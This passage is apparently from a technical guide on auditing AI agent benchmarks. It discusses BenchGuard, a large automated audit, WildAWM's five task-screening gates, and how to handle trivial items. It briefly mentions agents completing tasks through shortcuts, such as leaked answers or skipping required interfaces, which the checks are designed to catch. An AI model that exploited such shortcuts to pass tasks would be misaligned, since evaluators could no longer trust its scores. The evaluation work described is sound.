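| Disputes over defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Minor clarifications | 44 |
| Concrete contradictions that would change an answer | 24 |

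The last 24 described five distinct problems, because several models had reported the same ones. In one case the reference solution silently dropped two samples. All five models noticed this, but the expert revisions had not addressed it. So an unmatched finding is not always a false alarm, although most of these were of little use. Sorting them took less than an hour. Counting only issues that at least three models found would reduce the work, but would also lower the number of expert issues identified from 20 to 11.

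Larger audits work similarly. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 per task. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. *AgentSuite* presents another automated auditor, COBA, which also looks for mismatches between the parts of a task.

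BenchGuard would not flag an item that is correct but too easy, because none of its 14 fault types covers such items. For example, an item that asks for the number of free squares has consistent instructions, solution and grading. The instructions for the 168-benchmark audit cover tests that accept trivially wrong answers, but under them a task with a clear prompt and fair grading gets a clean result, even if it is too easy.

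Auditing only for faults can make a set easier. Removing the tasks that the larger audit flagged raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Those removals may well be right, but they are another filter for validity, which trivial items can pass. If 20 of 100 items are trivial and the audit removes 25 faulty, non-trivial ones, the trivial share rises from 20% to 27%.

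### Five gates in "Agent World Model in the Wild"

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, screen tasks by having agents attempt them. Their pipeline, WildAWM, writes tasks for agents that use a simulated personal computer through its graphical interface, its command line and a set of connected services. Agents built from three open models and six software frameworks make six attempts at each task, three of them with a hint. The task then has to pass five gates:

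1. **Judge consistency.** The task's grading program and two model-based judges must agree on all six attempts.
2. **Initial unsatisfaction.** The grading program must fail the untouched starting state.
3. **Solvability.** At least one attempt must succeed, and every successful attempt must use all the interfaces that the task was designed to require.
4. **Difficulty.** If all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy and goes back to the generator.
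5. **Counterfactual probe.** One of the judges hears that its verdict was wrong and must re-examine the evidence without changing its mind.

The pipeline accepted 53% of its candidates and produced 341 tasks. On average, each task needed 1.16 revisions for solvability, 1.09 for judge consistency and 0.39 for difficulty. Agents succeeded in 21.3% of attempts without hints and 45.6% of attempts with hints. Wang and colleagues checked the grading programs against three model judges on 100 attempts. The programs agreed with GLM-5.2, which had also written the tasks, on 95% of the attempts and with each of two outside models on 92%, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 100.

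Unlike BenchGuard, this pipeline would flag many items that are correct but too easy. An item that asks for a count of free squares would fail the difficulty gate because every agent would get it right. The solvability gate also catches some shortcuts, since an agent that succeeds without a required interface shows that the task doesn't need it.

The difficulty gate is lenient, though. A task passes if agents fail it at least once in three attempts, so a task they complete 80% of the time has a 49% chance of passing. If it is sent back for revision twice and returns no harder, its chance of passing at some point rises to 87%. The tasks also take a median of 76 tool calls, so a long chain of routine steps could be counted as hard.

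Wang and colleagues also trained a small model on data made with one gate removed at a time. Without the difficulty gate, the model's average score on four benchmarks fell from 31.9% to 26.4%. Most of the drop came from WildAWM's own held-out tasks, where the score fell from 21.6% to 7.6%. On the three outside benchmarks, the average fell by less than three points, and one score rose slightly. The gate seems to improve the training data, but these results don't measure how many trivial tasks it removed.

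| Fault | BenchGuard | WildAWM's gates |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions contradict the reference solution | Often finds it | Only if it upsets the attempts or the judges |
| The untouched starting state passes | Only if it is apparent from the files | Yes |
| No agent can complete the task | Only if the cause is apparent from the files | Yes, though a sound but very hard task fails too |
| The task is correct, but agents always complete it | No | Yes, usually |
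| The task is correct and tedious but needs no skill | No | No |

The last row is why the blind sample remains necessary even when both kinds of automation are available.

### Discard, repair or relabel

An auditor who finds a trivial item has three options, one of which is to discard it. This suits near-copies and items written to a brief that other items already cover. But if the trivial items cluster in one topic, discarding them all leaves a gap in the set's coverage. The auditor should also fix the rule for discarding before anyone compares models on the remaining items, because otherwise the choice of items could favour one model.

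An item is worth repairing if its premise is good and its shortcut, such as a leaked answer, can be removed. The repaired item has to go through every check again. Tu and colleagues recommend that a person approve each repair, because changing the instructions or grading also changes what the benchmark measures.

A sample can also reveal a fault that a program can then find in the rest of the set. *X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 of its synthetic programming tasks by hand and found wrong test outputs in 12.7%. Of those errors, 94% were empty expected outputs in tasks that didn't define an input and output format. *X-Coder* then filtered its whole collection for that pattern. The same method could work for trivial items that share a template. After filtering, the auditor needs a new random sample, because the first one was used to design the filter.

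Relabelling suits a sound item that is easy for its stated purpose but useful for another. For example, an item that asks for the number of free squares can test whether a model reads a grid correctly, as long as its results aren't reported under dynamic programming. Easy items can also help to compare small models. They should be scored separately so that they don't inflate the main score.

What the builder publishes should let a reader repeat the judgement:

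- the number of drafts and the acceptance rate at each requested level of difficulty
- each item's solve rate, with the names of the solvers and the number of attempts
- the share of planted items that passed, for each kind
- the size of the blind sample, the question put to reviewers, the number of trivial items they found and the upper limit that this implies
- model scores before and after the audit, as Wang and colleagues recommend in their study of 168 benchmarks

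*Beyond Task Completion* packages each task with the scores its grader gave to the starting state, the successful state and every wrong state. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) condenses its audits of three benchmarks into a "validity card" for each. The paper's software reruns each benchmark's scoring code without calling a model. If a model then writes the summary, the software rejects any number that doesn't appear in the audit data. The planted items should stay private, since a generator trained on them could learn to avoid only those shortcuts.
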